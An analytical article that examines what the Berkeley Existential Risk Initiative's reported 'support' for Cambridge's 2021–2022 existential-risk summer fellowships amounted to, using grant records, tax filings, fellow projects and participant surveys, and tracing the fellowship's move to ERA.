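# BERI and the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative summer fellowships, 2021–2022

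## BERI, CERI and the kinds of support a charity can give

The Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (CERI) is a network of academics and students at the University of Cambridge who work on reducing existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. It began as a university project in April 2021. In the summers of 2021 and 2022, it ran a research fellowship on AI risk and other threats of similar scale. The fellowship then became a separate organization, ERA. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a US public charity that gives university research groups free services and support, is listed in descriptions of CERI as one of its supporters.

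A summer research fellowship pays people early in their careers to spend some weeks on a research question, usually with a mentor and alongside other fellows. CERI's lasted ten weeks and took place in person in Cambridge, according to *Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative*, an entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. The named grants for those fellowships came from funders other than BERI, so "supporter" may not mean "funder" here. A charity can support a university group without giving it money, and BERI mostly works that way.

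### What BERI does, and why a university group would want it

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, founded BERI in 2017. Sawyer Bernath took over in 2020 and ran it during both of CERI's fellowship summers. Critch deliberately kept BERI outside any university because, according to the Long-Term Future Fund's early grant report *March 2017* (2017), an independent non-profit could help several organisations at once and act faster than a university could. Critch asked the fund for $50,000 and got $14,838.

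Writing as sawyer (2022) in *Should there be a BERI for animal welfare or global poverty?*, Bernath gave examples of jobs an outside charity can help with because they are hard to do efficiently through a university's finance office or hiring department. These included hiring a research assistant for a month at two days' notice, paying a contractor in another country, and buying from a supplier the university does not deal with. Others were more ordinary, such as paying for monthly software subscriptions or hiring a copy editor. Bernath thought the help also improved morale, because researchers could get on with projects they cared about. Most of BERI's collaborations were in AI research, but Bernath doubted that existential risk researchers faced unusually bad bureaucracy.

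Ozzie Gooen, then a guest manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, made the stronger claim in the fund's *May 2021* (2021) that BERI's practical help mattered less than the alternative route it offered for spending that universities tend not to fund. Gooen added that the most prestigious universities sometimes have the most restrictive rules. Gooen had used BERI to pay contractors on a forecasting project, Foretold.io, and was confident that the work could not have gone ahead otherwise. This is a satisfied user's testimony, but it explains why a group at a rich university might still want BERI to buy things for it.

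When BERI held an open call, any university-affiliated group or individual working on suitable projects could apply. The EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* dates two of these calls to 29 April 2021 and 17 May 2022. The second, sawyer's *BERI is seeking new collaborators* (2022), offered successful applicants free services such as buying equipment, food and software, running an Uber account for travel, and hiring experts to help with research. CERI seems to have been eligible, but that does not show that it applied. The deadlines were 20 June 2021 and 26 June 2022, which would have left little time to arrange help for a fellowship in the same summer.

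BERI was growing quickly in this period. It reported that it had provided a total of over $1 million in administrative and operational support by May 2020, over $2 million by April 2021 and over $4 million by May 2022. Its 2021 call also named Cambridge among the universities where it had helped groups. CERI was only starting in April 2021, so BERI almost certainly meant earlier work at Cambridge. Grantable's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, a page of data from funders' filings, lists a $20,000 gift in 2020 for BERI's collaboration with the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER).

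BERI had also been a grantmaker, which makes the word "support" harder to interpret. Intellispect, a site that republishes charities' tax data, counts 18 BERI grants since 2018, totalling $5.9 million. By the time of the CERI fellowships, BERI's grantmaking was shrinking, and it reported the closure of a grants programme in its 2022 filing. According to its 2021 filing, as republished by Siviq, BERI spent $1,834,579 on its collaborations with research groups, of which only $73,855, about 4%, was grants.

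### Four relations that all pass for "support"

A direct grant goes from a funder to the group that will spend it. A pass-through grant goes to one organisation, which spends it on another group's programme. In a fiscal sponsorship, an established charity legally houses a project and holds its money. In operational support, a charity does work or makes purchases for a group, such as hiring, travel and equipment, instead of giving it money. These differences matter most when someone later tries to work out who supported whom.

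| Relation | Who holds the money | Who is legally responsible | What public records show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct grant | The group, or the university it belongs to | The group or its university | The group's name in the funder's list of grants |
| Pass-through grant | The intermediary, until it spends the money or hands it on | The intermediary for its use of the grant; the group or its university for the programme | The intermediary as recipient, often with the group's name in the title or purpose |
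| Fiscal sponsorship | The sponsor, on the project's behalf | The sponsor, since the project usually has no legal existence of its own | The sponsor as recipient, sometimes with the project's name in brackets |
| Operational support | The charity, throughout | The charity for its own hires, contracts and purchases; the group or its university for the programme | Totals for travel, fees or salaries in the charity's accounts, rarely with the group's name |

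BERI has received a direct grant from Open Philanthropy, a large US grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, which recommended $100,000 for BERI's general support. BERI was both the recipient and the beneficiary of this grant.

Fiscal sponsorship is easy to miss in the records. BERI's 2024 filing, also on Siviq, lists a $16,000 grant to the research organisation Rethink Priorities. Apollo Research, an AI safety group, appears only in a bracketed note identifying Rethink Priorities as its fiscal sponsor. By 2024 BERI had come close to a sponsor's role itself, and described its main strategy as taking on "ethical and legal responsibility" for projects as a collaborator. The mission statements in its 2021 and 2022 filings mention only free services and support, so the later description is a poor guide to what BERI was doing when CERI ran its fellowships.

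Operational support is the hardest kind to trace. In 2021, for example, the Long-Term Future Fund gave $48,000 through BERI to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre at UC Berkeley, for the work of two research engineers, Cody Wild and Steven Wang. BERI's filing for that year, as shown on Siviq, lists Wild as a machine learning engineer employed by BERI, with base pay of $106,134. The entry doesn't connect Wild to the centre, so a reader would need the funder's report to know which group was getting the help.

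Funders' records vary in detail. Grantable lists a $1,596,000 grant to BERI whose purpose line names several beneficiaries, including a Stanford initiative and an Oxford institute. The purpose line for the Silicon Valley Community Foundation's $703,000 grant in 2021 reads only "Public Safety". BERI's filings are even vaguer about services. For 2022, Intellispect shows $323,968 for travel and $147,659 for conferences and meetings, but the programme description names five universities and "several others", and no research groups. It also shows $298,299 in foreign grants without naming a recipient. A group's absence from these documents is therefore weak evidence that BERI did nothing for it, and the totals cannot show that BERI helped any particular group.

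### The Stanford fellowship as a test case

The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) ran a summer fellowship much like CERI's. Open Philanthropy recommended $210,000 to BERI in 2021 for stipends for SERI's fellows. A further $400,000 followed in June 2022, which Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* (2022) describes as support for BERI's collaboration with SERI on the fellowship, which matched promising students with mentors. That page dates the earlier grant to March 2021, while *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* (2021), published by Open Philanthropy's partner foundation Good Ventures, dates it to May.

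Both are pass-through grants by the definition above, since BERI received the money and its purpose was to fund SERI's fellowship. BERI could have forwarded the money to Stanford or paid the fellows itself, and the 2021 accounts on Siviq allow a rough check. BERI made $605,082 of grants that year, of which $531,227 went to Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs for regranting. The remaining $73,855 is far too little to include $210,000 of stipends. If BERI spent the money that summer, most of it must have been recorded under another heading, most likely the $1,072,313 of fees for services.

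So the same money could appear as a pass-through grant in the funder's database and as operational support in BERI's accounts, with SERI named only in the database. The 2022 money is harder to trace. BERI gave $126,500 to individuals in the United States that year, which might include some stipends. Its only two named US grantees were the Center for Applied Rationality and, again, Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs, so Stanford does not appear as a grantee.

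SERI also received $60,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund in 2021, which listed SERI as the grantee and BERI as the organisation the money would pass through. The money was for about a year of stipends and researcher support, seed grants to graduate students, a spring conference and future courses, and some of it went towards BERI's own core costs. Gooen guessed that a dollar given for BERI's help would do somewhat more good than an extra dollar given to the group itself, because BERI's help would make existing projects run more smoothly.

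This did not make BERI a fiscal sponsor of SERI, which was based at Stanford and could receive money in other ways. Open Philanthropy lists SERI itself as the recipient of grants of $1,500,000 and $630,000. It evidently funded SERI both directly and through BERI, using BERI for the summer stipends. Gooen's point about restrictive universities is a plausible reason, though there is no explanation on either fellowship grant page.

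The Stanford fellowships are a useful comparison for CERI because they show how much of a public record a BERI-funded fellowship could leave. Each of the two fellowship grants has a public page that names BERI and SERI and gives an amount. Smaller help, such as paying for a few flights or a web developer's invoice, would not have left a similar record.

### What BERI's collaborators thought of the help

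In January 2022 BERI sent an anonymous survey to 58 of the people it had helped, including at least one from each of its 14 university collaborations, to find out whether its help had made a difference. The 28 who replied estimated that 35% of the projects BERI had helped would not have happened without it, and that another 54% would have happened, but more slowly or with more of their own time and effort. They reported that BERI had made 1% of projects slower or more difficult.

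On those figures, about one project in ten would have gone just as well without BERI. That is a very good result for an administrative service, but I would not rely on it too heavily.

BERI ran the survey itself. It asked 58 people who had received its services for free, deliberately favouring those it had helped recently, and 30 did not answer. The percentages are respondents' guesses about what would have happened otherwise, and the averages count every respondent equally, whether BERI had helped them with one project or twenty. The 1% is the average of 23 answers, of which 22 were zero and one was 20%.

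In the written comments, one respondent praised BERI for help with processes that were "otherwise incredibly painful or impossible", and another doubted that they could have set up their organisation without it. Four people answered the question about what they disliked. One joked that there should be more of BERI, one could think of nothing, and one found its advice good about 90% of the time. The fourth had left their organisation, lost their eligibility for BERI's operational support and had to move their operations elsewhere. Support that depends on a university affiliation can end when the affiliation does, which is a drawback for a project that might outgrow its university.

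## Who paid for the 2021 and 2022 fellowships, and what is recorded of BERI's part

The traceable money for CERI's two fellowships came from two grants, and BERI neither made nor received either. The first, of $50,450, paid fellows in the summer of 2021. The second was ten times larger and supported the 2022 programme.

### The 2021 grant

The EA Infrastructure Fund, which pays for projects that build the effective altruism community, made the 2021 grant to EA Cambridge, the movement's local group, to pay ten fellows, which comes to $5,045 each. *May-August 2021* (Daniel, Shlegeris and colleagues, 2021) reported the grant that November, but the fund's managers had decided on that round's grants between May and August.

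The managers chose the grant as one of three highlights among 42 worth a total of $1,700,346. Their reasoning was about summer fellowships in general. From what they had seen of earlier ones at the Centre for Effective Altruism and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, they thought such programmes could familiarise people with effective altruist thinking and let them test whether research suited them. CERI was a few months old and had no record to judge. The fund was also fairly generous in that round. It accepted 71% of applications, excluding those withdrawn or rejected at the outset, a rate the managers thought looked high at first glance. The grant is therefore only weak evidence about CERI in particular, though it is good evidence that the fund liked the fellowship format.

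It isn't quite clear whose fellowship the fund thought it was paying for. Daniel and colleagues described it as EA Cambridge's own, under CERI's name. EA Cambridge received the grant, which was a direct grant if CERI was then part of EA Cambridge and a pass-through grant if CERI was already a separate body.

Besides the ten stipends, the fellowship needed rooms and people to organise it. The fund directed groups to a separate Centre for Effective Altruism scheme for costs such as room bookings, advertising and food, and EA Cambridge could have used it. BERI could also have covered some of these costs, or volunteers could have kept them low. The fund's report gives no figure for any of them.

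### The 2022 grant

In March 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended $509,543 to CERI itself, for a summer programme in Cambridge for students researching how to reduce existential risk. It had invited applications for outreach projects that would expand the community of people who want to improve the long-term future. So both funders were paying mainly to bring people into a field, and neither gave a particular piece of research as its reason.

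The change of funder fits a policy that the EA Infrastructure Fund had tentatively adopted by November 2021. By default, the fund would not support organisations that already had Open Philanthropy grants and planned to ask for more. Once CERI had its large grant, it would have needed a special reason to return to the smaller fund.

The 2022 grant averages about $21,200 for each of 24 places, compared with $5,045 for each of ten fellows in 2021. These averages don't show that the fellowship became four times as expensive, because the grants covered different things. The 2021 grant covered only payments to fellows. The 2022 grant supported a programme that CERI advertised as an all-expenses-paid summer with a generous stipend, so it presumably also covered housing, food and travel, and perhaps staff. The 2021 cohort may also have been larger than the ten fellows the fund agreed to pay for.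 A fair comparison would need either the 2022 stipend alone or the full cost of the 2021 programme, and the grant records contain neither.

### An unexplained $240,000

The EA Forum's entry on CERI puts Open Philanthropy's funding for the 2022 fellowship at "nearly $750,000" as of July 2022, about $240,000 more than the grant above. The entry's edit history does little to explain the difference. An earlier version gave the same amount as of June, and its only source was Open Philanthropy's grants database.

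There is no sign of a second grant to CERI, though one would be the simplest explanation. When editors of the EA Forum entry later updated the total to cover ERA, they cited one Open Philanthropy grant to CERI, for the summer research programme, and one to ERA. If CERI had received a second grant, they should have cited it too.

Open Philanthropy may instead have changed the amount after the entry's editors copied it, since it sometimes revises its grant pages. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — David Krueger Collaboration* (2022) records $40,000 to BERI in April 2022 for work with David Krueger, an AI researcher then at Cambridge. Open Philanthropy's page for what looks like the same grant gives $140,050 and notes an update in August 2023. That amount went up, though, while CERI's would have had to go down, for instance because CERI returned unspent money. Grantees do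 return money, and BERI's 2023 accounts, on Siviq, include $389,745 for the return of grant funds, but nothing connects a refund to CERI.

Adding the 2021 grant doesn't explain the difference either. Open Philanthropy had given the EA Infrastructure Fund $500,000 by November 2021, so an editor might loosely have counted the fund's $50,450 as Open Philanthropy money, but about $190,000 would still be unexplained. The editor may have known of an award that Open Philanthropy never published, or may have made a mistake.

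The gap is unexplained, and $509,543 is the safer figure because it comes from the funder. The higher total would put the 2022 average at about $31,000 a place, which is another reason not to rely on the per-place averages.

### BERI's absence from the grant records

Neither funder mentioned BERI in describing its grant. The omission matters more for 2022, because Open Philanthropy did name BERI when it paid for other university work through it. The closest comparison is the Krueger grant, which funded a Cambridge collaboration and came a month after CERI's grant. Open Philanthropy listed BERI as the recipient of the Krueger grant, but listed CERI as the recipient of the fellowship grant.

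BERI therefore probably did not hold the $509,543, either through a pass-through grant or as a fiscal sponsor. This does not indicate whether BERI helped with services.

A private donor could also have given BERI money to help CERI without leaving a public trace. BERI says on its *Transparency* page that it names only donors who have agreed to be named and adds the other donations together. Contributors' names are redacted in the public copy of its 2021 tax filing.

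BERI may have needed such a donor to help on any large scale. At the end of 2021 it had $2,372,706 in net assets, but donors had restricted $1,900,588 of that, leaving $472,118 for BERI to use as it liked across all of its collaborations. The filing doesn't list the terms of the restrictions, and some may have been loose enough to allow help for a new Cambridge group. A large gift to CERI from BERI's unrestricted funds would still have been a surprising choice.

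### What BERI's tax filings can rule out

US charities file an annual return, Form 990, which includes a schedule of their activities abroad. BERI's tax year is the calendar year, so each summer's CERI fellowship falls within a single filing. BERI did not name CERI in its programme descriptions for 2021, 2022 or 2023. The published data on its foreign spending for 2021 and 2023 list regions and kinds of activity, but not recipients.

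| Filing | Universities BERI named | Grants abroad | Services in Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Berkeley, Oxford, Stanford "and several others" | $3,000, of which $2,100 in Europe | $418,374 |
| 2022 | Berkeley, MIT, Oxford, Stanford, UMass Amherst "and several others" | $298,299, no regional split shown | No figure shown |
| 2023 | Berkeley, MIT, Oxford, Cambridge, UMass Amherst, Stanford, Princeton | $618,336, of which $586,336 in Europe | $249,413 |

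BERI's 2021 accounts almost rule out a direct grant. Apart from one large payment for regranting, BERI gave away $73,855 that year. According to Siviq, $61,755 of this went to US organisations, $9,100 to individuals in the United States and $3,000 abroad. A US organisation could in theory have sent money on to Cambridge, but a direct grant from BERI to a Cambridge group cannot have exceeded $2,100, which is less than half of what the EA Infrastructure Fund provided for a single fellow.

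In 2021, BERI spent about 200 times as much on services in Europe as it gave there in grants. It reported 77 people working on those services in the region, although it had only 13 employees in total, so most of the 77 must have been contractors or others paid for particular jobs. They cost about $5,400 each on average, which is close to CERI's stipend. But an average over 77 people doing unspecified work is no evidence that BERI paid the ten fellows, whose stipends already had a funder. BERI also supported groups in Oxford, so some of the spending may have been for them. The European total shows that BERI had the means to help a group in Cambridge, but not that it did.

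Even that limit on grants cannot be set for 2022, because Intellispect's extract does not split the much larger foreign total by region. Some or none of that total could have gone to CERI.

BERI's other costs in 2022 also look more like those of a charity helping with residential programmes. Its travel spending was seven times the 2021 level, and its spending on premises rose from $2,576 to $108,768. Open Philanthropy's 2022 grant to BERI for the Stanford fellowship could account for much of the increase, and BERI was growing in general, so these figures are weak evidence that it helped with CERI's second summer. The totals are also too large for a small contribution to be noticeable. If BERI had bought a $500 flight for each of CERI's 24 fellows, the $12,000 would have been under 4% of its travel spending.

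If BERI had played a much bigger role in CERI's fellowship, its reports would probably show it. In 2023 BERI reported a separate programme entry for ML Alignment Theory Scholars (MATS), a ten-week AI safety research programme that cost $3,722,621 that year. CERI's fellowship has no such entry in 2021 or 2022. At $509,543, it would have made up about 15% of BERI's 2022 spending, a large share to leave unmentioned if BERI had been running the programme itself.

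### How much weight the missing name can bear

BERI's lists of universities were never complete, and they changed from one document to the next. BERI named Cambridge in its 2021 call for collaborators but not in its tax filing for the same year. Its 2023 filing included Cambridge, but *BERI is seeking new trial collaborators* (elizabethcooper and sawyer, 2023) mentioned only Berkeley, Oxford, Stanford, MIT "and more". A reader who had only one document from each year could easily conclude, wrongly, that BERI didn't work in Cambridge.

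BERI's collaborator survey gives an idea of how much of its work was not publicly visible. In 2021, BERI helped 47 of the 58 people it surveyed. CERI could have been among its 14 university collaborations, but the survey comments don't show whether it was, because BERI removed identifying details.

Cambridge's appearance in the 2023 filing is not evidence about CERI's fellowships either. By then the fellowship had become ERA, and BERI had other ties to the university through Krueger and its earlier work with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Any of these would be enough to put Cambridge on the list.

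No amount, date or service in the grant pages, filings, calls or survey connects BERI to CERI, so there is nothing to classify as one of the four kinds of support. Operational support fits most easily with the description of BERI as a supporter, because BERI could have provided it without appearing in these records. This shows only that such support was possible, and the same argument could be made about a group that BERI never helped.

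BERI's annual reports for 2021 and 2022 are the best place to look for an answer. BERI describes them as qualitative summaries of all its activities, a kind of detail that tax forms leave out. None of the evidence above comes from these reports, and a line in either one about flights, a contractor or a stipend for CERI would be stronger evidence than all the totals in the filings.

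## The fellows, their work and what the programme achieved

CERI's second fellowship was much bigger than its first. According to Daniel and colleagues, ten fellows researched existential risks for eight weeks in 2021. In 2022, 24 fellows worked for ten weeks, from 4 July to 9 September, lived at Emmanuel College and shared an office in central Cambridge. The EA Forum describes the programme as ten weeks long, which is correct only for 2022.

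### What CERI offered

In 2022 CERI offered each fellow a stipend of £5,600 (about $7,400 at the time), with free accommodation, food and travel. Fellows also had weekly guidance from a mentor and trips to Oxford and London. If the ten fellows of 2021 shared their grant equally, each received about $630 a week, compared with $740 in 2022. On that assumption, weekly pay rose by about 17%, which explains little of the fourfold rise in funding per place. The 24 stipends came to about $178,000, roughly a third of the 2022 grant.

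Mentors could earn £40 an hour, according to CERI's *Mentor Interest Form for the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative Summer Research Fellowship*. This was probably a small cost, since an hour a week for each of the 24 fellows would have come to £9,600 over the summer. CERI sent prospective mentors a list of fellows with matching interests, and the leaders of its research streams arranged the pairings before the fellowship began.

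CERI wasn't entirely consistent about the fellowship's purpose. When it invited applications, it said that an incredibly successful project would slightly reduce the risk of extinction or permanent collapse, and it called learning and testing one's fit for research a secondary goal. By September the order had changed, and Aldred (2022) wrote in *CERI Research Symposium Presentations (incl. Youtube links)* that the programme was more about training future researchers than about what they produced that summer. On that view, the fellowship succeeded with anyone who went on to do important work because of it, even if their report was mediocre, while an excellent report counted for much less if its author would have had the same career anyway.

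### Five research streams

The 2022 fellowship had streams for AI safety, biosecurity, nuclear risk, extreme climate change, and "miscellaneous and meta" projects. The last took research that fitted none of the others, such as space governance, forecasting or how to choose between risks. CERI had no ready pool of mentors for that stream, so *Miscellaneous & Meta X-Risk Overview* (Aldred, 2022) asked applicants to it to name possible mentors themselves.

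CERI divided the AI stream into two areas. Alignment covered how an AI system might end up with goals its designers didn't intend, either because people communicated their wishes badly or because the system developed intermediate goals of its own. It also included ways to control such a system or intervene. Governance and policy covered the economic and political conditions under which developers build advanced AI, its misuse, and its interaction with other dangerous technologies. CERI didn't set particular problems, but wanted fellows to ask what could go wrong, imagine solutions and break them down into questions they could make progress on.

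It expected around ten AI fellows, but only six appear under AI in Aldred's list of talks from the closing symposium. The list includes 21 of the 24 fellows.

| Stream | Fellows listed | One of the projects |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 6 | An "empathy mechanism" for AI agents |
| Biosecurity | 6 | Faster detection of disease outbreaks in West Africa |
| Nuclear risk | 4 | The risk of nuclear war between India and Pakistan |
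| Extreme climate change | 2 | Risks connected with research into reflecting sunlight to cool the Earth |
| Miscellaneous and meta | 3 | Better institutions for governing space |

More fellows worked on AI than the stream totals suggest. Jim Buhler, in the miscellaneous stream, studied cooperation and conflict between AI systems, and Peter Rautenbach, in the nuclear stream, studied machine learning in nuclear command. CERI kept five of the 19 talks off its YouTube channel, in some cases because spreading the information might be dangerous.

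### Three projects

Alexander Davies, mentored by the Cambridge researcher Lauro Langosco, gave a talk on surprising ways in which neural networks generalise, or perform on examples outside their training data. In March 2023 the two published a paper on the subject, *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, with David Krueger, BERI's collaborator at Cambridge. The paper does not mention CERI, but the fellow, mentor and topic all match, so it very likely grew out of the fellowship.

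The paper tries to explain grokking and double descent. In grokking, a network learns its training examples perfectly while doing no better than chance on new ones, and only much later starts to get the new ones right. In double descent, performance on new examples improves, worsens as the network fits its training data too closely, then improves again as the network's capacity grows. Davies and colleagues proposed that both happen because networks learn different patterns at different speeds. In their account, a network first learns a simple rule of thumb that generalises well, then a pattern that fits the training examples but generalises badly. A pattern that is learned more slowly but generalises well eventually takes over, because the training process favours it.

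They put this into a small mathematical model. The chance that a given pattern classifies a training example correctly at time *t* is

*p*(*t*) = γ / (1 + e^(−α(*t* − *b*)))

where γ is the best success rate the pattern can reach, α is how quickly the network learns it, and *b* is the midpoint of the learning curve. The network classifies a training example correctly if at least one pattern does, so with three patterns its training accuracy is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃). For new examples, the model also gives each pattern a score for how well it generalises, and gives extra weight to the slow pattern that training favours. By changing only γ for the rule of thumb and the slow pattern, the researchers could turn a double-descent curve into a grokking curve.

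A model with so many adjustable numbers can fit many different curves, so its fit is modest evidence. A better test was the prediction that, if grokking and double descent are the same thing, grokking should appear as networks get bigger, as well as when they train for longer. Davies and colleagues trained small transformers of different sizes, the type of network behind language models, to do division in a number system that wraps around at 97. They found grokking as the networks got bigger, the first demonstration of this effect. The experiment covered one arithmetic task, far from the advanced systems that made them think a theory of generalisation might matter for safety.

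Rautenbach's project was more directly connected to catastrophe. *Machine Learning and Nuclear Command* (Rautenbach, 2022) examined how automated systems, especially those used for early warning, could make the accidental use of nuclear weapons more likely. A system can mistake something harmless for an attack, and people may trust it too much and hand decisions over to it too early. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles with the highest level of confidence. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, doubted it, partly because a real attack would have been much larger, and correctly reported a false alarm. Rautenbach worried that more automation could remove this sort of doubt.

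Rautenbach found no complete solution, but recommended updating nuclear policy, funding more research and teaching operators the limits of their systems. In *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control* (2022), an article published that September, Rautenbach also acknowledged that AI could prevent human errors in a crisis. Nuclear command systems are highly classified, so Rautenbach had to rely on past accidents, published research and officials' public statements. The work plausibly explains how an accident could happen, but doesn't estimate how likely one is. The report is dated November, and Rautenbach had further grant support after the ten-week Cambridge fellowship ended, so it wasn't purely a product of the fellowship.

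In a biosecurity project, Hanna Pálya and Oscar Delaney studied whether companies that make DNA to order are technically able to do the screening called for in existing guidance. They compared checking orders against lists with using machine learning to help predict what a sequence would do. By December they had written a policy briefing and were preparing an academic review, according to CSER's *CERI Fellows 2022* (2022). Lalitha Sundaram, a CSER researcher, was a mentor on the project.

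### Getting in

About 650 people applied for the 24 places in 2022, an acceptance rate of 3.7%. CERI supplied these figures for a survey it ran that year with SERI and CHERI, a similar programme in Switzerland. SERI took 33 of about 325 applicants, or 10%, and CHERI took 21 of about 80, or 26%. CERI's lower acceptance rate may have had more to do with its advertising and generous terms than with the quality of its training.

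ERA later reported that more than 60% of the 2022 fellows, or at least 15 of the 24, were undergraduates. CERI had particularly encouraged undergraduates to apply.

The first stage of the application had essay questions that took about two hours. Two people assessed each application without knowing whose it was, and the best candidates went on to an interview. One reader complained in the comments on ERA's launch announcement that this wasted a lot of people's time. The reader knew applicants who had spent more than five hours on applications to fellowships like CERI's and were frustrated to get no feedback. The reader calculated that even if only the weakest fifth of the 650 applicants had spent an hour each, a 20-minute form would have saved them 87 hours in total.

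That estimate was very cautious. If each application took two hours, applicants spent about 1,300 hours in total, or roughly one hour for every seven that the fellows later spent on the programme, assuming a 40-hour week.

A former fellow replied that writing a proposal had been worthwhile in itself, because it meant reading research agendas and checking that the idea filled a real gap. They said they would have thought so even if they had been rejected, but admitted they might be biased. They also guessed that giving individual feedback would take someone a few hundred hours. The organisers answered that they had deliberately chosen a long application to help people explore the field and organise their thoughts, and that several applicants had told them they learned something.

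The organisers had a point, but several people out of 650 is not many, and those who felt they had wasted an afternoon had less reason to write in. The organisers also didn't address the reader's main suggestion, a short first round. People who passed it could still have written the essays and learned from them, and the rest would have lost much less time.

### Did it work?

Buck Shlegeris, who evaluated the 2021 grant for the EA Infrastructure Fund, thought the programme "went well", based on survey data and a rough sense of the fellows. The fund's report includes no survey figures, and the fund was judging its own grant, so the assessment mainly shows that nothing went obviously wrong.

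More evidence is available for 2022. The joint survey of SERI, CERI and CHERI fellows consisted of questionnaires at the beginning, middle and end of the summer. Of the 78 fellows, 68 answered at least one and 50 answered the last, but only 20 completed all three. The answers were anonymous, and fellows had to re-enter a code they had made up earlier, so first and last answers could be matched for only 25 people. The survey's author had helped to design CERI's application process.

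Fellows across all three programmes rated their gain in research skill at an average of 5.7 out of 10, where 5 meant the gain they would expect from an academic internship of the same length. This is a weak result even at face value. The middle of a scale from 1 to 10 is 5.5, so people with no strong opinion would have produced nearly the same average. Many of CERI's fellows were undergraduates and may never have done an academic internship to compare it with.

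Fellows' comfort with taking on a large research project hardly changed overall. Many became slightly more comfortable and a few much less so. Comfort with starting an organisation or running a big event rose by more at all three programmes, although none of them mainly taught those skills. Fellows may still have learned about research, since people who try it for the first time often find out how hard it is and can become more skilled but less confident in the same summer. The survey's author suggested that mentors' ratings would be a better measure.

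A more basic problem with self-ratings is that a survey of fellows alone cannot show how much they would have improved without the fellowship. If a fellow's research skill rose from 4 to 6 over the summer but would have reached 5 in an ordinary internship, the fellowship caused only half of the improvement. Many fellows had other options. When asked what they would have done otherwise, they most often mentioned another internship, research or study on their own, a job elsewhere in effective altruism, or nothing related to their careers.

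Selection makes the programme's effect harder to judge, because CERI may have chosen people who had already made up their minds. At the start, fellows put the chance that they would spend at least five years working on existential risk at about 80%, which left little room for them to become more committed, and the figure didn't rise during the summer. The organiser of a similar fellowship at the University of Chicago, where about two-thirds of fellows were new to the subject, reported a dramatic rise in how important the newcomers thought it was.

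CERI fellows did enjoy their programme more, rating it about a point higher out of 10 than fellows elsewhere, perhaps because nearly all of them attended in person. Across the three programmes, fellows who attended at least partly in person finished with about ten people they would feel comfortable asking for a career favour, compared with four for those who were fully remote. This is some of the most useful evidence in the survey because the question is concrete and the gap is large. But fellows who attended in person for only part of the time did about as well as those who stayed all summer, so CERI may not have needed to house everyone for ten weeks. One CERI fellow had a poor summer, reporting that they lost 200 hours to organisational problems, half of a full-time fellowship, and rating their research skill gain at 1 out of 10.

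Some fellows went on to closely related work. Rautenbach is now a part-time PhD candidate studying how AI affects human decisions in nuclear crises, according to the European Leadership Network's *Peter Rautenbach*. Davies joined the founding team of the UK AI Safety Institute and began a PhD at Oxford in 2024, according to OATML's *Xander Davies*. But Davies had founded an AI safety group as a student at Harvard, so it is hard to credit the fellowship with that career.

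ERA profiled two other fellows from 2022. Catherine Brewer, who had studied AI and state surveillance, went on to a summer fellowship at GovAI, an AI governance research group. Sarah Weiler, who had surveyed the field of nuclear risk, became a data scientist at the European Commission. Weiler made the most specific claim about the fellowship's effect, saying that an invitation to a later nuclear risk project would have been very unlikely without it. ERA warned that its profiles were neither proof of impact nor a representative sample.

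CERI had 650 applicants for 24 places, so it must have turned down people who were nearly as strong as those it accepted. They would have made a good comparison group. If CERI had followed both groups for a few years, it could have seen whether the fellows were more likely than the rejected applicants to be working on existential risk.

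## How the fellowship left CERI and became ERA

CERI ran its second and last fellowship in summer 2022. On 13 December, three months after it ended, Nandini Shiralkar announced the launch of the Existential Risk Alliance (ERA), a new non-profit project that would run the programme from 2023. CERI would become a Cambridge student group and work with the local community through projects such as HackX.

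By then CERI was supporting several projects. Students alone ran some of them, including an introductory course on existential risks. Shiralkar had founded the fellowship while studying engineering at Cambridge, but according to ERA, students and full-time community builders ran it together. The split roughly followed this difference, with the fellowship leaving CERI and the student group staying.

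CERI did not simply change its name to ERA, and Open Philanthropy gave CERI a separate grant a year after the split. Later accounts do not clearly separate the two. In *Introducing the Insights of an ERA Forum Sequence*, Shiralkar, writing as nandini (2023), described ERA as "previously known as CERI" and dated it to 2021. ERA's website still counts every summer since 2021 as its own, which is fair as a history of the fellowship.

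### Dropping "Cambridge" from the name

Shiralkar found the old name too easy to confuse with others, and listed CHERI, CERI, SERI, BERI and LERI as the ones she knew of. A new name would save time explaining which group this was, and might help it reach different people. She also liked that "ERA" was short and had positive associations.

One reader commented that they would have kept "Cambridge" in the name because its prestige seemed more important than avoiding some confusion. They thought effective altruists tended to underrate prestige. Shiralkar replied that the new name gave ERA more freedom to change direction, for example by running a similar programme somewhere else, and that this outweighed the loss. The 2023 programme would still be called the ERA Cambridge Fellowship.

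With her last point, she conceded much of the objection, since applicants would still see "Cambridge" in the fellowship's name. Applications fell only slightly, from about 650 in 2022 to more than 600 in 2023, although these totals don't show whether the same kind of people applied. The freedom to move has mattered little to the main programme so far. *Apply to the Cambridge ERA AI Fellowship 2027*, the latest call for applicants, still has the city in its title, and the programme still brings fellows there.

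### What "independent" meant in law

ERA had left CERI but was not yet legally independent. In March 2023, Futerman's *Existential Risk Alliance Summer Research Fellowship* (2023) invited members of a geoengineering mailing list to apply, with a link to the careers site of Rethink Priorities, the research organisation that also sponsored Apollo Research. By July, Shiralkar was describing ERA as a project fiscally sponsored by Rethink Priorities. Rethink Priorities' 2023 tax filing, republished in Impala's *Rethink Priorities*, lists ERA among the projects it sponsored or incubated that year.

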